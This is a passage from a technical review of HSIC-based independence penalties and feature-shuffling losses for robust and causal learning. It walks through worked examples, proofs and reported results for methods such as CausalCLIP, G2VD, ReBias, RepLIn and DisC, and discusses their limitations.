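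Mooij and colleagues also tried eight real pairs of variables, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Choosing the direction with the larger p-value gave the right answer for six pairs and the wrong one for one, and left one undecided. The count of six overstates the method's success a little, because at their threshold of 0.01 the test accepted exactly one direction for only four pairs, all correctly. Both ordinary regressions were right about the pair that the HSIC fit got wrong, and they attributed the HSIC fit's error to overfitting.

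### Why independent residuals identify the function

Suppose Y = f*(X) + N, with N independent of X, and let d(X) = f*(X) − f(X) be the error of the model f before noise. The residual Y − f(X) is then d(X) + N, and its average at a given input x is d(x) plus the average of N. If the residual is independent of X, this average is the same for every x, so d is constant. The model therefore differs from f* only by a constant, at least on the inputs that occur in training.

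HSIC can't determine the model's constant term because adding 5 to every prediction subtracts 5 from every residual, which doesn't change whether the residuals are independent of the inputs. If the noise has mean zero, the user can recover the constant after training by adding the mean training residual to every prediction.

Suppose the label depends only on a core feature C, and the noise is independent of C and Z. Then f* ignores Z, however often Z accompanies C in the training data. But with enough data and a flexible model, least squares would also find f*, so the choice of loss matters when data are limited or the model can't represent f*.

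### Greenfeld and Shalit's guarantees

Their theory relies on a property of HSIC. The covariance between a function of X and a function of the residual is at most the product of the two functions' norms times √HSIC. As before, each norm comes from a kernel and measures how large and rough a function is. Because N is independent of X, the covariance between d(X) and the residual is just the variance of d(X), so

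Var d(X) ≤ (norm of d) × (norm of the identity function) × √HSIC

A low HSIC therefore means that f has nearly the right shape. Turning the covariance into a variance requires assuming that the noise is additive and independent. The bound also requires d to belong to the function space of the kernel on X, which restricts both f* and the models considered. The residual kernel's space must contain the identity function, at least on the range of the residuals.

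A second bound concerns unseen input distributions. Let w(x) be the probability density of input x after the shift divided by its density in training. If the distribution of labels given the input stays the same, then

new loss − training loss = Cov(w(X), loss) ≤ (norm of w) × (norm of the loss function) × √HSIC

For example, suppose half the training data come from weekends and the average loss is 1 on weekdays and 3 on weekends. If the weekend share then rises to 90%, the ratios are 0.2 for weekdays and 1.8 for weekends, and the average loss rises from 2 to 2.8. This increase of 0.8 is the covariance between the ratio and the loss. If the residuals had the same distribution on both kinds of day, the average loss would not change.

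The norm of w limits the size of the shift, because the norm is large if a rare kind of input becomes common or if the ratio changes abruptly between similar inputs. If a kind of input never occurred in training, the ratio doesn't exist. This bound doesn't assume additive noise, but it requires the loss to have a finite norm, which again rules out squared error with a Gaussian kernel.

Both bounds use the population HSIC, while training uses an estimate. Greenfeld and Shalit's learnability result shows that, with high probability, the estimate is close to the true value for every function in the model class at once. Without this guarantee, training could search the class and find a function whose estimated HSIC is low but whose population HSIC is not. The estimation error has one term for the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels, and another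 that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The proof assumes that the kernels are bounded and that a small change in a prediction changes the residual kernel only slightly. For linear models with bounded weights, both terms shrink like 1/√n. Since both bounds contain √HSIC, halving the estimation error's contribution to either one can take 16 times as much data.

The result doesn't guarantee that training finds the best function. HSIC is generally not convex in the model's parameters, so an optimiser can stop at a poor solution. If the residual kernel has a fixed bandwidth, HSIC can also approach zero while the residuals still depend heavily on X. This happens when X is continuous and the model's predictions vary so much with X that almost all pairs of residuals are far apart and have a kernel similarity near zero. Bounding the parameters or updating the bandwidth during training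 prevents this.

### Experiments under covariate shift

Greenfeld and Shalit tested the HSIC loss under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs is supposed to change. They first compared it with squared and absolute error on synthetic linear data with normal, Laplacian or skewed exponential noise. Squared error suits normal noise and absolute error suits Laplacian noise, but HSIC can be used without knowing the noise distribution. In a second test, models predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, for a season missing from the training data. The classification tests used rotated handwritten digits, after training on upright ones, and microscope images of cells from new experimental conditions.

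They report that the HSIC loss outperformed standard losses on shifted data and gave the best results at the time on the cell images. The bound doesn't explain all of these results. Digits rotated by up to 45 degrees are largely absent from a set of upright digits, so the density ratio that the bound requires doesn't exist. In the rental data, people may respond differently to the same temperature in spring and autumn, which would violate the assumption that the relation stays fixed.

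### When the noise varies with the input

If the variance of the noise depends on X, even the correct function leaves residuals that depend on X, and minimising HSIC can favour a wrong one. Suppose half of all days are snowy and the rest are clear. A delivery always takes 30 minutes on clear days, while on snowy days it takes 39 minutes with probability 80% and 44 minutes otherwise. Least squares predicts the averages, 30 and 40. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 minute, HSIC is lowest when the two predictions differ by 9 minutes, because the most common residual is then the same in both kinds of weather. The squared MMD between the two groups of residuals is 0.08 with this difference and 0.71 with the correct difference of 10. Setting the constant so that the residuals average zero gives predictions of 30.5 and 39.5, each half a minute from the correct average.

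*On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) divides each residual by an estimate of the noise's spread at that input before testing independence. This works if only the scale of the noise changes with the input, which isn't true of the deliveries. Dividing by the spread also makes causal direction harder to detect in small samples because, as *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models* (2023) points out, removing differences in both average and spread may leave only very weak dependence to find.

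Classification almost always has this problem. Greenfeld and Shalit represent the label as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and subtract the predicted probabilities to get the residual. Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of the first is 90% for some inputs and 50% for others. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has residuals with variance 0.09 for the first group of inputs and 0.25 for the second, so the HSIC between its residuals and the inputs is above zero.

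Other models can reduce the dependence but can't remove it. If the label is uncertain given the input, the residual for the first class is either 1 − f(x) or −f(x). Two such inputs have the same distribution of residuals only if they have the same prediction and the same true probability. HSIC can therefore reach zero only if the input determines the label or gives no information about it. In all other cases, the argument that independent residuals identify f* fails. The covariate-shift bound still holds, but the HSIC in it can't be zero.

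### Hidden common causes and instruments

If X and Y have an unobserved common cause, the HSIC between X and the residual can be exactly zero for a function that isn't the causal one. Let X = U + V and Y = 2X + U + N, where U, V and N are independent standard normal variables and U is unobserved. The causal slope is 2, but its residual, U + N, depends on X through U. A slope of 2.5 makes the residual independent of X, so minimizing HSIC selects 2.5. This slope predicts best as long as the distribution stays the same. If the variance of V rises from 1 to 9, its expected squared error rises from 1.5 to 3.5, while the causal slope's error stays at 2. This shift also changes the distribution of Y given X, so Greenfeld and Shalit's bound doesn't apply.

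*Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) adapts the loss to this problem by requiring the residual to be independent of an instrument A rather than of X. An instrument influences X, is independent of the hidden cause, and affects Y only through X. If A is added to X in the example, the residual Y − bX contains (2 − b)A, so it is independent of A only if b = 2.

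Older instrumental-variable methods, such as two-stage least squares, require only zero correlation between the residual and the instrument. Requiring full independence can help when the instrument changes the spread of X but not its average. In simulations of this case with 1,000 observations, two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares. Saengkyongam and colleagues' method did much better than both.

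They also proved that if the residual is independent of A, the expected loss stays the same under any new distribution of A within the values seen in training. The residual has the same distribution at every value of A, so changing how often each value occurs doesn't affect the loss. This holds even if the data don't determine the causal function. One version of the method therefore adds a prediction loss to choose the most accurate of the functions with independent residuals. It gives this loss the largest weight at which a test still doesn't reject independence. Because HSIC isn't convex, the method starts from the least-squares solution and restarts from random parameters if the test rejects independence.

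They applied the method to a survey of 3,010 young men, using whether someone grew up near a four-year college as the instrument for years of education. The outcome was the logarithm of wages.

| Method | Effect of a year of education | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC with the instrument | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

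An effect of 0.160 means about 17% higher wages per year of education. The interval is narrower than the one from two-stage least squares, but it depends on a stronger assumption. If growing up near a college affected wages other than through education, even if it changed only their spread, the residuals for the true effect would depend on the instrument.

Other recent work uses HSIC on residuals for different purposes. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tests whether two variables are conditionally independent by regressing both on a third and computing the HSIC between the residuals. The proof again assumes that the noise is independent of the variable used for prediction. *RI-Loss* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep noise out of a forecasting model's predictions by adding a term to the squared-error loss that rewards dependence between the residuals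 and a random noise series.

### When the label causes the input

In anti-causal data, there is usually no function whose residuals are independent of the input. Suppose Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X is Y plus or minus 1, also with equal probability. If X = 0, Y could be −1 or 1, but every other value of X determines Y. The residual therefore has two possible values when X = 0 and only one otherwise, whatever the model predicts. *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022) notes that even if the noise has constant variance in the causal direction, its variance usually changes with the input in the reverse direction.

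The covariate-shift bound tends to fail too. It assumes that the distribution of labels given the input stays fixed, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) argues that this should hold only in causal data. In the example, if Y = 1 becomes three times as common as Y = −1, the best prediction at X = 0 changes from 0 to 0.5.

Normally distributed data are an exception in which the residuals can be independent of the inputs, but the predictor can still fail when a spurious association changes. Let Y have a standard normal distribution, let the core feature C be Y plus normal noise of variance 1, and let the spurious feature S be Y plus independent normal noise of variance 0.25. The least-squares predictor is (C + 4S)/6. Its residual is independent of C and S, so the HSIC between the residual and the inputs is zero, even though the predictor gives S four times as much weight as C. If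 the association reverses and S becomes −Y plus the same noise, the predictor's expected squared error rises from 0.17 to 2.39. Always predicting zero has an error of 1, and the best predictor based on C alone has an error of 0.5 both before and after the shift.

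## Networks split into a core branch and a spurious branch

Splitting a network into a core branch and a spurious branch is another method that doesn't need Z to be recorded. Only the core branch makes the prediction, and penalising the HSIC between the two branches is meant to keep spurious information out of the core branch.

Detectors of AI-generated images and videos have recently adopted this design. A detector trained on the output of one generator tends to learn that generator's traces and then miss fakes from other generators. Ideally, the core branch holds the traces that all generators leave, and the spurious branch holds features specific to one generator, dataset or compression method.

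### Detectors for images and video

*CausalCLIP* (Liu, Qin and He, 2025) starts from CLIP, a public model that matches images to text, and leaves its weights unchanged. CLIP turns an image into a vector E. A small network computes a mask M, with a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of E. The core branch is E multiplied by M, coordinate by coordinate, and the spurious branch is E multiplied by 1 − M.

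One classifier learns to tell real images from generated ones using the core branch. An adversary learns to do the same from the spurious branch, and the mask learns to make it fail. Three more terms penalise the size of the mask, the HSIC between the branches, and any change in the prediction when random coordinates of the core branch are deleted during training. The HSIC term uses Gaussian kernels with the median bandwidth, and training uses batches of 256 images.

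The adversary seems to push the mask in the wrong direction, because spurious features predict the label in training. In the toy dataset, if the spurious branch held S, the adversary could guess the label correctly 90% of the time. The mask can prevent this only by moving S into the core branch, since every coordinate must go to one branch or the other. The penalty on the size of the mask discourages this, but it doesn't distinguish core coordinates from spurious ones.

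CausalCLIP nevertheless did well on unfamiliar generators. After training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, it averaged 90.0% accuracy on eight test sets that did not come from diffusion models, compared with 83.1% for VIB-Net, the best earlier detector. After training on ProGAN, an older type of generator, it averaged 80.9% on seven diffusion models, compared with 76.2% for NPR, the best earlier detector on that test. However, when trained on Stable Diffusion images, CausalCLIP scored lower than VIB-Net on Midjourney images, at 80.7% compared with 88.1%.

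*G2VD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the spurious branch its own task. It adds a third kind of video to the real and generated ones by passing real videos through a variational autoencoder (VAE), which many video generators use to compress and decode video. The decoded copy keeps the original's content and style but carries traces of the decoding. The method then restores the original's high-frequency amplitudes and blends in up to half of the original's pixel values, so that differences in compression or colour are less likely to reveal which video is the copy. It draws the VAE for each batch from a pool of 14, which discourages the detector from learning the quirks of any one.

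The core branch learns to classify these copies as fake, while the spurious branch learns to classify them as real. Style and subject matter don't distinguish a real video from its copy, so the core branch has to use other features. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two classification losses and the HSIC between the branches. Only the core branch is needed after training.

Du and colleagues trained on videos from four generators and tested on four others, with real videos from a different source. The table compares their detector with an ordinary one built on the same CLIP network.

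| Test videos | Ordinary training | G2VD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.6% | 79.9% |
| CogVideo | 81.5% | 96.4% |
| Mora | 93.4% | 99.7% |
| MuseV | 53.9% | 93.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 10.3% | 90.1% |
| All videos | 66.9% | 91.9% |

The improvement is smaller than the overall figures suggest because four fifths of the test videos were generated, so a detector that called every video fake would score 80%. With real and generated videos weighted equally, accuracy rises from about 77% to 87%. That is still a large gain, but G2VD wrongly flags a fifth of real videos, about three times as many as before. Compressing the frames as JPEGs at quality 60 also lowered its overall accuracy to 62.9%.

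### How much the HSIC term adds

Neither detector's ablation removes the HSIC term alone. Liu, Qin and He switched off whole modules. Accuracy over all 15 test sets was 65.4% with neither the feature-factorisation module nor the adversarial masking module, 79.4% with factorisation alone, 70.7% with masking alone, and 90.5% with both. The HSIC term might account for much of this gain or none of it.

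For G2VD, adding the VAE copies to ordinary training raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points across four backbone networks. Adding the split classifier, which includes both the spurious branch and the HSIC term, raised it by another 5.4 points. On three other video collections, where ordinary training already scored above 90%, the copies added 2.7 points and the split classifier added 0.6. The HSIC term therefore can't explain most of G2VD's improvement unless it also makes the copies more useful.

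Du and colleagues also tested the spurious branch as a detector. It did about as well as the core branch on the training generators, but on new generators it lost 32 to 38 points, while the core branch lost 6 to 9. The branches clearly learned different things, but they were trained with opposite labels for the VAE copies, which could produce this difference without any HSIC penalty.

Liu, Zou and Hong (2026) provide a cleaner ablation in *CausalDisenSeg*, which outlines brain tumours in MRI scans when some of the four usual scan types are missing. Their core branch is a map of spatial features meant to capture anatomy. Their spurious branch averages over all positions, leaving a short vector meant to capture the look of a scan type. A decoder reconstructs each scan from both branches. They added their losses one at a time and measured the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and true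 outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. With the reconstruction loss, the score averaged 78.5, and adding the HSIC term raised it to 80.7. In the full system, halving the weight of the HSIC term lowered the score by 0.9 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 0.5. These figures have no error bars, so it isn't clear how much of the difference would remain over repeated training runs.

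ReBias penalises the HSIC between a model and a deliberately biased one. Without the penalty, the main model trains as usual, so comparing results with and without it also isolates the penalty's effect. Bahng and colleagues tested ReBias on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The biased model could process only single pixels at a time, so it could detect colour but not shape. The table gives accuracy on test images with random background colours.

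| Training images with their digit's usual colour | Ordinary training | ReBias |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% |

The penalty helped most when few images broke the pattern, but did not help when 1% did. On photographs, where texture was the suspected shortcut, ReBias raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.5% on a measure that gives more weight to unusual textures. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.7 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

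*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) varied the weight of the penalty directly. Its method, RepLIn, learns one representation for a cause A and another for its effect B. RepLIn needs some interventional data, in which B was set at random and is therefore independent of A. It penalises HSIC only on those examples. A second term rewards dependence between each representation and its own variable.

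In a linear simulation, raising the HSIC weight from 0.001 to 1 lowered the error in predicting A on interventional data from 1.89 to 1.76. Sreekumar and Boddeti acknowledge that the benefit may be marginal. The best of about 27,700 combinations of the two weights reached an error of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for a fully robust model. Along one series of settings, the error fell steeply and then rose again as the weight on the second term increased, but the dependence between the representations stayed close to zero, so both good and bad models had a low penalty.

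The full method improved accuracy much more on synthetic data than on face photographs. In a synthetic problem where half the training data were interventional, it raised accuracy on interventional data from 76.9% to 87.9%. The face photographs were sampled so that smiling and gender were associated in one half of the training set and unrelated in the other. Accuracy at detecting smiles rose only from 81.1% to 82.0% when the two were unrelated, and fell from 91.4% to 86.0% when they were associated. The gap between the two cases shrank by more than half, but mostly because accuracy fell in the associated case.

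### Three ways to split the toy dataset

HSIC is symmetric, so even a value of zero can't show which branch holds the core feature. It also measures dependence only on what the spurious branch contains, which may not be all of Z. If the spurious branch is empty, for instance, HSIC is zero even when the core branch encodes Z.

The correct split can even have a higher penalty than a wrong one. In the toy dataset, C has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and S has 0.8. C and S are independent given the label, so their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A network that separates them perfectly therefore has dependent branches. The table shows this split and two others, using Gaussian kernels with σ = 1.

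| Core branch | Spurious branch | HSIC | HSIC within each label | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | S | 0.043 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| S | C | 0.043 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| S | Whether C and S agree | 0 | 0.009 | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the branches are exactly independent because C and S agree 74% of the time whichever value S takes. S and the agreement together determine C, so this split would also satisfy a reconstruction loss. An adversary would get no information about the label from the spurious branch, because C and S also agree 74% of the time for both labels. The prediction loss is lower for this split than for the correct one, at 0.33 against 0.50. Training a flexible network with all these losses would therefore favor putting the spurious feature in the core branch.

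Penalising HSIC within each label removes the penalty on the correct split and adds one to the split in the last row. It still doesn't distinguish between the splits in the first two rows, and the prediction loss is lower for the wrong one.

G2VD has a similar conflict between its losses. Its two branches are trained to agree with each other on real videos and on generated ones, and to differ only on the VAE copies. If a batch contained equal numbers of each, the correct answers of the two branches would have a correlation of 0.5, so two branches that were always correct could not be independent. Adding a fourth group, of real videos with the style of generated ones, would remove this correlation, but such videos seem hard to make without leaving the traces that the detector uses.

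The models in ReBias can't have been independent either. On test images with the usual colours, both the main model and the biased one were almost 100% accurate, so the features of both determined the digit. Accuracy on random colours still improved as the HSIC fell during training. Bahng and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require independence. When the biased model represents two images similarly, such as a 3 and an 8 on the same background, the penalty pushes the main model to separate them, and vice versa.

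The conflict disappears if the true core and spurious features are independent in the data that the penalty uses. RepLIn meets this condition by computing the penalty only on interventional examples. The MRI data nearly meet it already, because every patient in the training set has all four types of scan, so scan type is unrelated to anatomy. This may be one reason the HSIC term helped there.

### Deciding which branch is core

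Sreekumar and Boddeti analysed what determines which variable each representation contains in a linear version of their problem. Apart from solutions that discard useful information, only two splits minimise the dependence, the correct one and the reverse, in which each representation contains the other's variable. The prediction losses then determine which split training favours. Sreekumar and Boddeti proved that the correct split has the lower training error if the share of interventional data is large enough.

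Without such data, the choice may be impossible. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, consider data pooled from several environments, such as different hospitals, with no record of which example came from where. They call a feature invariant if it is a direct cause of the label. Their example has two binary features and two equally common environments, and the same pooled data can arise in two ways:

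| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| First feature agrees with the label | 75% in both environments | 80% and 70% |
| Second feature agrees with the label | 80% and 90% | 85% in both environments |
| Invariant feature | First | Second |

In process A, the second feature agrees with the label 85% of the time on average. In process B, the first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time on average. The two processes have the same joint frequencies, so any training method, with or without an HSIC penalty, produces the same model from both, and that model must be wrong for at least one of them. Lin and colleagues proved that a similar pair of processes exists for pooled data in general. Someone therefore has to supply further information, such as the environment labels, or make assumptions that happen to be right.

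Experiments with coloured digits confirmed this. EIIL, which estimates the environments from the errors of an initial model, reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the invariant feature, but only 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

The VAE copies in G2VD supply information of this kind. They build in the assumption that generators share the traces left by decoding, and they produced most of the improvement. CausalCLIP trains only on real images and the output of a single generator, so nothing in its training data shows which traces other generators would share. Its success probably depends on what CLIP's features already represent and on how the mask selects them.

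### What a batch can detect

The usual estimate of HSIC from a batch of m examples is too high on average. If the branches are independent and the kernels give every example a similarity of 1 with itself, its expected value is

(1 − k̄)(1 − l̄)/(m − 1)

where k̄ and l̄ are the average similarities between two different examples in each branch. For two independent features that are ±1 with equal probability, this is 0.0007 in a batch of 256 and 0.012 in a batch of 16. The true HSIC of C and S is 0.043, so the bias is tolerable here unless the batch is very small. With only two examples, the estimate is simply (1 − k)(1 − l), where k and l are their similarities in the two branches. It is then zero only if the examples are identical in one branch, which has nothing to do with independence.

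This bias affects training because it depends on the features. Making a branch's features more alike across examples raises k̄ and lowers the estimate. The penalty therefore rewards the network for compressing its features even when the branches are already independent.

High-dimensional branches are harder. Suppose each branch has 100 independent coordinates with standard normal distributions, except that one coordinate of the core branch is an exact copy of one in the spurious branch. This is serious leakage, since the predictor could use the copied coordinate freely. With σ² = 200, about the median squared distance, and batches of 256, the relevant quantities are:

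| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| True HSIC due to the copied coordinate | 0.000009 |
| Upward bias of the usual estimate | 0.0006 |
| Random variation between batches (standard deviation) | 0.000005 |

The bias is 66 times the signal, and the signal is less than twice the random variation. With 768 coordinates per branch, the random variation would be about four times the signal. Averaging over many batches reduces the variation, but the penalty is still tiny. If the copied coordinate lowered the prediction loss by 0.25, as S does in the toy dataset, λ would have to exceed about 27,000 to make removing it worthwhile.

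### Shrinking and inflating the features

With a fixed bandwidth, a network can also lower the HSIC by shrinking its features. If the core branch holds C as ±0.1 instead of ±1, its HSIC with S drops from 0.043 to 0.001, and at ±0.01 it is 0.00001. Once the distances between feature values are small compared with the bandwidth, shrinking one branch tenfold divides the HSIC by about 100, and shrinking both tenfold divides it by about 10,000. The next layer can recover the ±0.01 feature exactly by multiplying it by 100. The mutual information between the branches, which measures how much either reveals about the other, is 0.12 nats at every scale.

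Scaling up the features can hide dependence between the branches, as it can with residuals. Once each example is similar only to itself in both branches, the estimate approaches 1/(m − 1) for a batch of m examples, even if the two branches are identical. For a batch of 256, this is about 0.004.

### Repairs and their limits

CausalCLIP uses the median bandwidth, which scales with the features, so rescaling a whole branch doesn't change the HSIC. But because all coordinates share one bandwidth, shrinking a single coordinate can still lower the HSIC. In the 100-dimensional example, shrinking only the copied coordinate tenfold would barely change the median distance but would cut the HSIC about a hundredfold. The next layer could again undo the shrinking.

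**Normalised HSIC**, which RepLIn uses, divides HSIC(U, V) by the square root of HSIC(U, U) × HSIC(V, V). For C and S it is 0.23 at any scale. For features with more than two values, scale still matters when the bandwidth is fixed, because a Gaussian kernel on very small features detects little except correlation. In the earlier example where u is −1, 0 or 1 and v = u², shrinking both features tenfold with σ = 1 lowers their normalised HSIC from 0.26 to 0.0025. Batch bias is a larger problem in high dimensions. For two fully independent branches of 100 normal coordinates, a batch of 256 gives a normalised value of about 0.4 if all three HSIC terms use the usual estimate, which is higher than the true value of 0.23 for C and S.

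The unbiased estimator in ReBias leaves out the comparison of each example with itself and corrects the remaining terms, so its expected value is correct for any batch of at least four examples. It can be negative on a single batch, and it doesn't reduce random variation or the effects of scale.

A held-out test can find leakage that the penalty missed. With 10,000 held-out examples, the random variation in the 100-dimensional example falls to about 0.0000001, and the copied coordinate stands out clearly. Sreekumar and Boddeti also evaluate with a different measure, kernel canonical correlation. It measures the single strongest relation between the two representations, whereas HSIC adds up the strengths of all of them, so a network trained to satisfy one may still fail the other.

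Such a test checks the core branch only against the spurious branch. It would accept the third split in the toy dataset and reject the correct one. If Z is recorded for some held-out examples, it is more informative to train a new classifier to predict Z from the core branch, preferably on data where Z is unrelated to the label. If they are related, the classifier may succeed only because the core feature reveals the label.

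### A claim of zero mutual information

Liu, Zou and Hong state that minimising their HSIC loss ensures that the core branch "contains zero mutual information" with the spurious branch. They also call minimising HSIC equivalent to minimising mutual information. With a Gaussian kernel, the true values of HSIC and mutual information are zero in exactly the same cases, but away from zero they can behave quite differently. Shrinking C reduces HSIC by a factor of more than 4,000 without changing the mutual information.

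Training is also not guaranteed to bring the HSIC term to zero, because it is one of several terms in a weighted sum, and the optimiser can leave some dependence in place if that improves the outlines or reconstructions. The HSIC estimate is also less reliable because the core branch is a three-dimensional map with very many values, and because Liu, Zou and Hong trained on a single graphics card, which usually means small batches for scans of this kind.

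Their design doesn't rely on the claim. They acknowledge elsewhere that separating the features can't guarantee a core branch free of bias, and they add two losses to address the remaining bias. One trains a predictor that sees only the spurious branch to give every tissue class the same probability. The other penalises overlap between the regions the two branches highlight. These losses raised the Dice score by a further 1.2 and 1.1 points.

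The evidence offered for separation is a plot of the spurious branch's features, which form four distinct clusters, one for each scan type. This suggests that the spurious branch encodes scan type, but the core branch could encode it too. Training a classifier to predict scan type from the core branch's features, and testing it on new patients, would check this directly.

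## Shuffling the spurious part of a representation between examples

Penalising the HSIC between two branches doesn't directly constrain how the predictor uses them. A permutation loss does. It gives each example the spurious branch of another example and penalises any resulting change or error in the prediction. It also needs no kernel or bandwidth, which avoids the errors in estimating HSIC from a batch. Training repeats four steps:

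1. The network encodes each example i in the batch as a core vector cᵢ and a spurious vector sᵢ.
2. The program draws a random permutation π of the batch.
3. It combines each core vector with the spurious vector that the permutation assigns to it, giving (cᵢ, s_π(i)).
4. The predictor takes the combined vector, and the loss compares its output either with the label of example i or with the prediction for the original pair (cᵢ, sᵢ).

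We call these two choices the label version and the consistency version. The consistency version does nothing if the predictor reads only the core branch, because shuffling then can't affect the output. So the predictor has to receive both branches and learn to ignore the spurious one.

Suppose that in the toy dataset the core branch holds C and the spurious branch holds S. After a shuffle, S agrees with the label only half the time, while C still agrees 80% of the time. The ordinary predictor, which uses both features, has a loss of 0.25 on the original examples and 0.88 on the shuffled ones. The predictor that uses only C has a loss of 0.50 on both.

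Methods that use the label version usually train on original and shuffled examples together, which reduces the predictor's reliance on S but doesn't eliminate it. With equal weights, S agrees with the label 70% of the time in the combined data. The best predictor's log-odds from S then fall from 2.2 to 0.85, while those from C stay at 1.4. The prediction now follows C whenever C and S disagree, so accuracy is 80% both before and after the shift. If the shuffled examples count ten times as much as the originals, the log-odds from S fall to 0.15.

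### Images, graphs and network designs

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, used the label version for images without recording Z. They train two encoders, each with its own classifier, and both classifiers receive the output vectors of both encoders. To make one encoder pick up the spurious feature, they train it with a generalised cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability given to the true label and q is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient times p^q, so the examples the classifier already gets right count most, which favours whatever is easiest to learn.

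The core encoder is instead trained with more weight on examples where the spurious classifier does poorly. Each example's weight is the spurious classifier's loss divided by the sum of the two classifiers' losses. In the toy dataset, suppose the spurious classifier uses only S, the core classifier uses only C, and each outputs the training frequencies as probabilities. The weights then lower the agreement between S and the label from 90% to 74%, and raise the agreement between C and the label from 80% to 93%. Neither classifier's loss updates the other's encoder.

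Shuffling begins after 10,000 training steps. The core classifier is then trained to predict the label of the example the core vector came from, and the spurious classifier is trained to predict the label of the example the spurious vector came from.

Shuffling is meant to produce more varied counterexamples. In one version of Lee and colleagues' coloured digits, 54,509 training images had their digit's usual colour and only 491 were counterexamples with a different colour. Giving those 491 more weight doesn't add new shapes, and a network can memorise them. In a test of this, drawing half of each batch from a small pool of counterexamples gave 67.2% accuracy on test images with unbiased colours, while drawing only 1% of each batch from a pool five times as large gave 78.0%. Shuffling adds variety by also using shapes from the images with usual colours to make new counterexamples.

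The ablation shows how much each part contributed. The task with the face photographs was to tell young people from old ones. All but 96 of the 19,200 training images showed young women or old men, while the test images showed only young men and old women.

| Training | Coloured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 56.9% |
| Two encoders, no shuffling | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Shuffling from the start | 72.3% | 61.3% |
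| Shuffling after 10,000 steps | 81.7% | 63.9% |

On the digits, the two encoders and the weights account for most of the improvement, and shuffling too early did not help. The differences between rows are less certain for the faces because the standard deviations over three runs were mostly 2 to 3 points. ReBias, which uses a biased model suited to detecting colour, reached 87.4% on the same digits. The core classifier also still partly used the spurious branch. In a separate check on the digits, giving it the spurious vectors of other images lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 71.4%.

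Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, adapted the method to graphs in a version called DisC. They turned pictures of digits on coloured backgrounds into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image. A network scores each edge between 0 and 1. One of two graph networks receives the edges weighted by this score, and the other receives them weighted by one minus the score. The losses and the shuffle are much like those of Lee and colleagues.

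When 90% of the training digits had their usual background, an ordinary graph network reached 29.0% accuracy on test data with unrelated backgrounds. With the same type of network, Lee and colleagues' method reached 56.7% and DisC reached 78.1%. DisC still reached 77.7% on background colours that never occurred in training. It helped much less on pictures of clothing with a weaker association between clothing type and background, where one of the three networks tested did no better with DisC than without it.

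Shuffling improved DisC further, but it seldom helped Lee and colleagues' method on these graphs and sometimes made it worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that recombined vectors act as noise unless the branches are well separated. Their mask doesn't guarantee this separation. It hides edges but leaves every node's colour visible to both branches, so training still has to determine which branch uses the colour.

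*CARL* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies random re-pairing to a regression-like task, predicting how well a neural network design will perform after training. It splits each design's graph into a critical and a redundant part. It then recombines the learned vectors for these parts, because recombining the designs directly could produce an invalid network, such as one without an output. One loss trains the model to rank designs correctly from the critical vector, and another requires the same ranking after re-pairing with random redundant vectors. A third trains the redundant vector to predict the same average performance for every design.

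The rankings were scored with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. After training on 0.5% of the designs in one benchmark, CARL's tau was 0.601 with neither the re-pairing loss nor the loss on the redundant vector, at most 0.636 with one of them, and 0.656 with both. The best competing method scored 0.590, so CARL was slightly ahead even without either loss. Raising both loss weights from 0.5 to 1 lowered tau to 0.617.

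### Swapping columns in a table

Shuffling can also work without any training. TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables that takes labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows without updating its weights. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) adds a copy of each context row that keeps the original label but takes its spurious columns from a different environment, such as another hospital.

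They measured reliance on the spurious columns as the average change in the prediction when a new row's spurious columns change, divided by the average change when its core columns change. In synthetic data with a strong spurious association, swapping cut this ratio from 5.78 to 0.07. Changing the core columns also moved the predictions about nine times as much as before, so TabPFN had switched to the core columns instead of ignoring its input.

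Despite this, its error in new environments did not fall (3.49 before, 3.54 after). A simpler method, drawing the context rows evenly from all environments, reduced the ratio only to 2.17 but lowered the error to 3.18. It had a lower error than swapping in all five settings that Vlontzos and colleagues tried with TabPFN. With ridge regression, swapping did reduce the error, from 5.15 to 3.39, although the ratio fell only from 3.56 to 0.93. Low reliance on a spurious feature therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions after a shift, so researchers should report both the ratio and the error.

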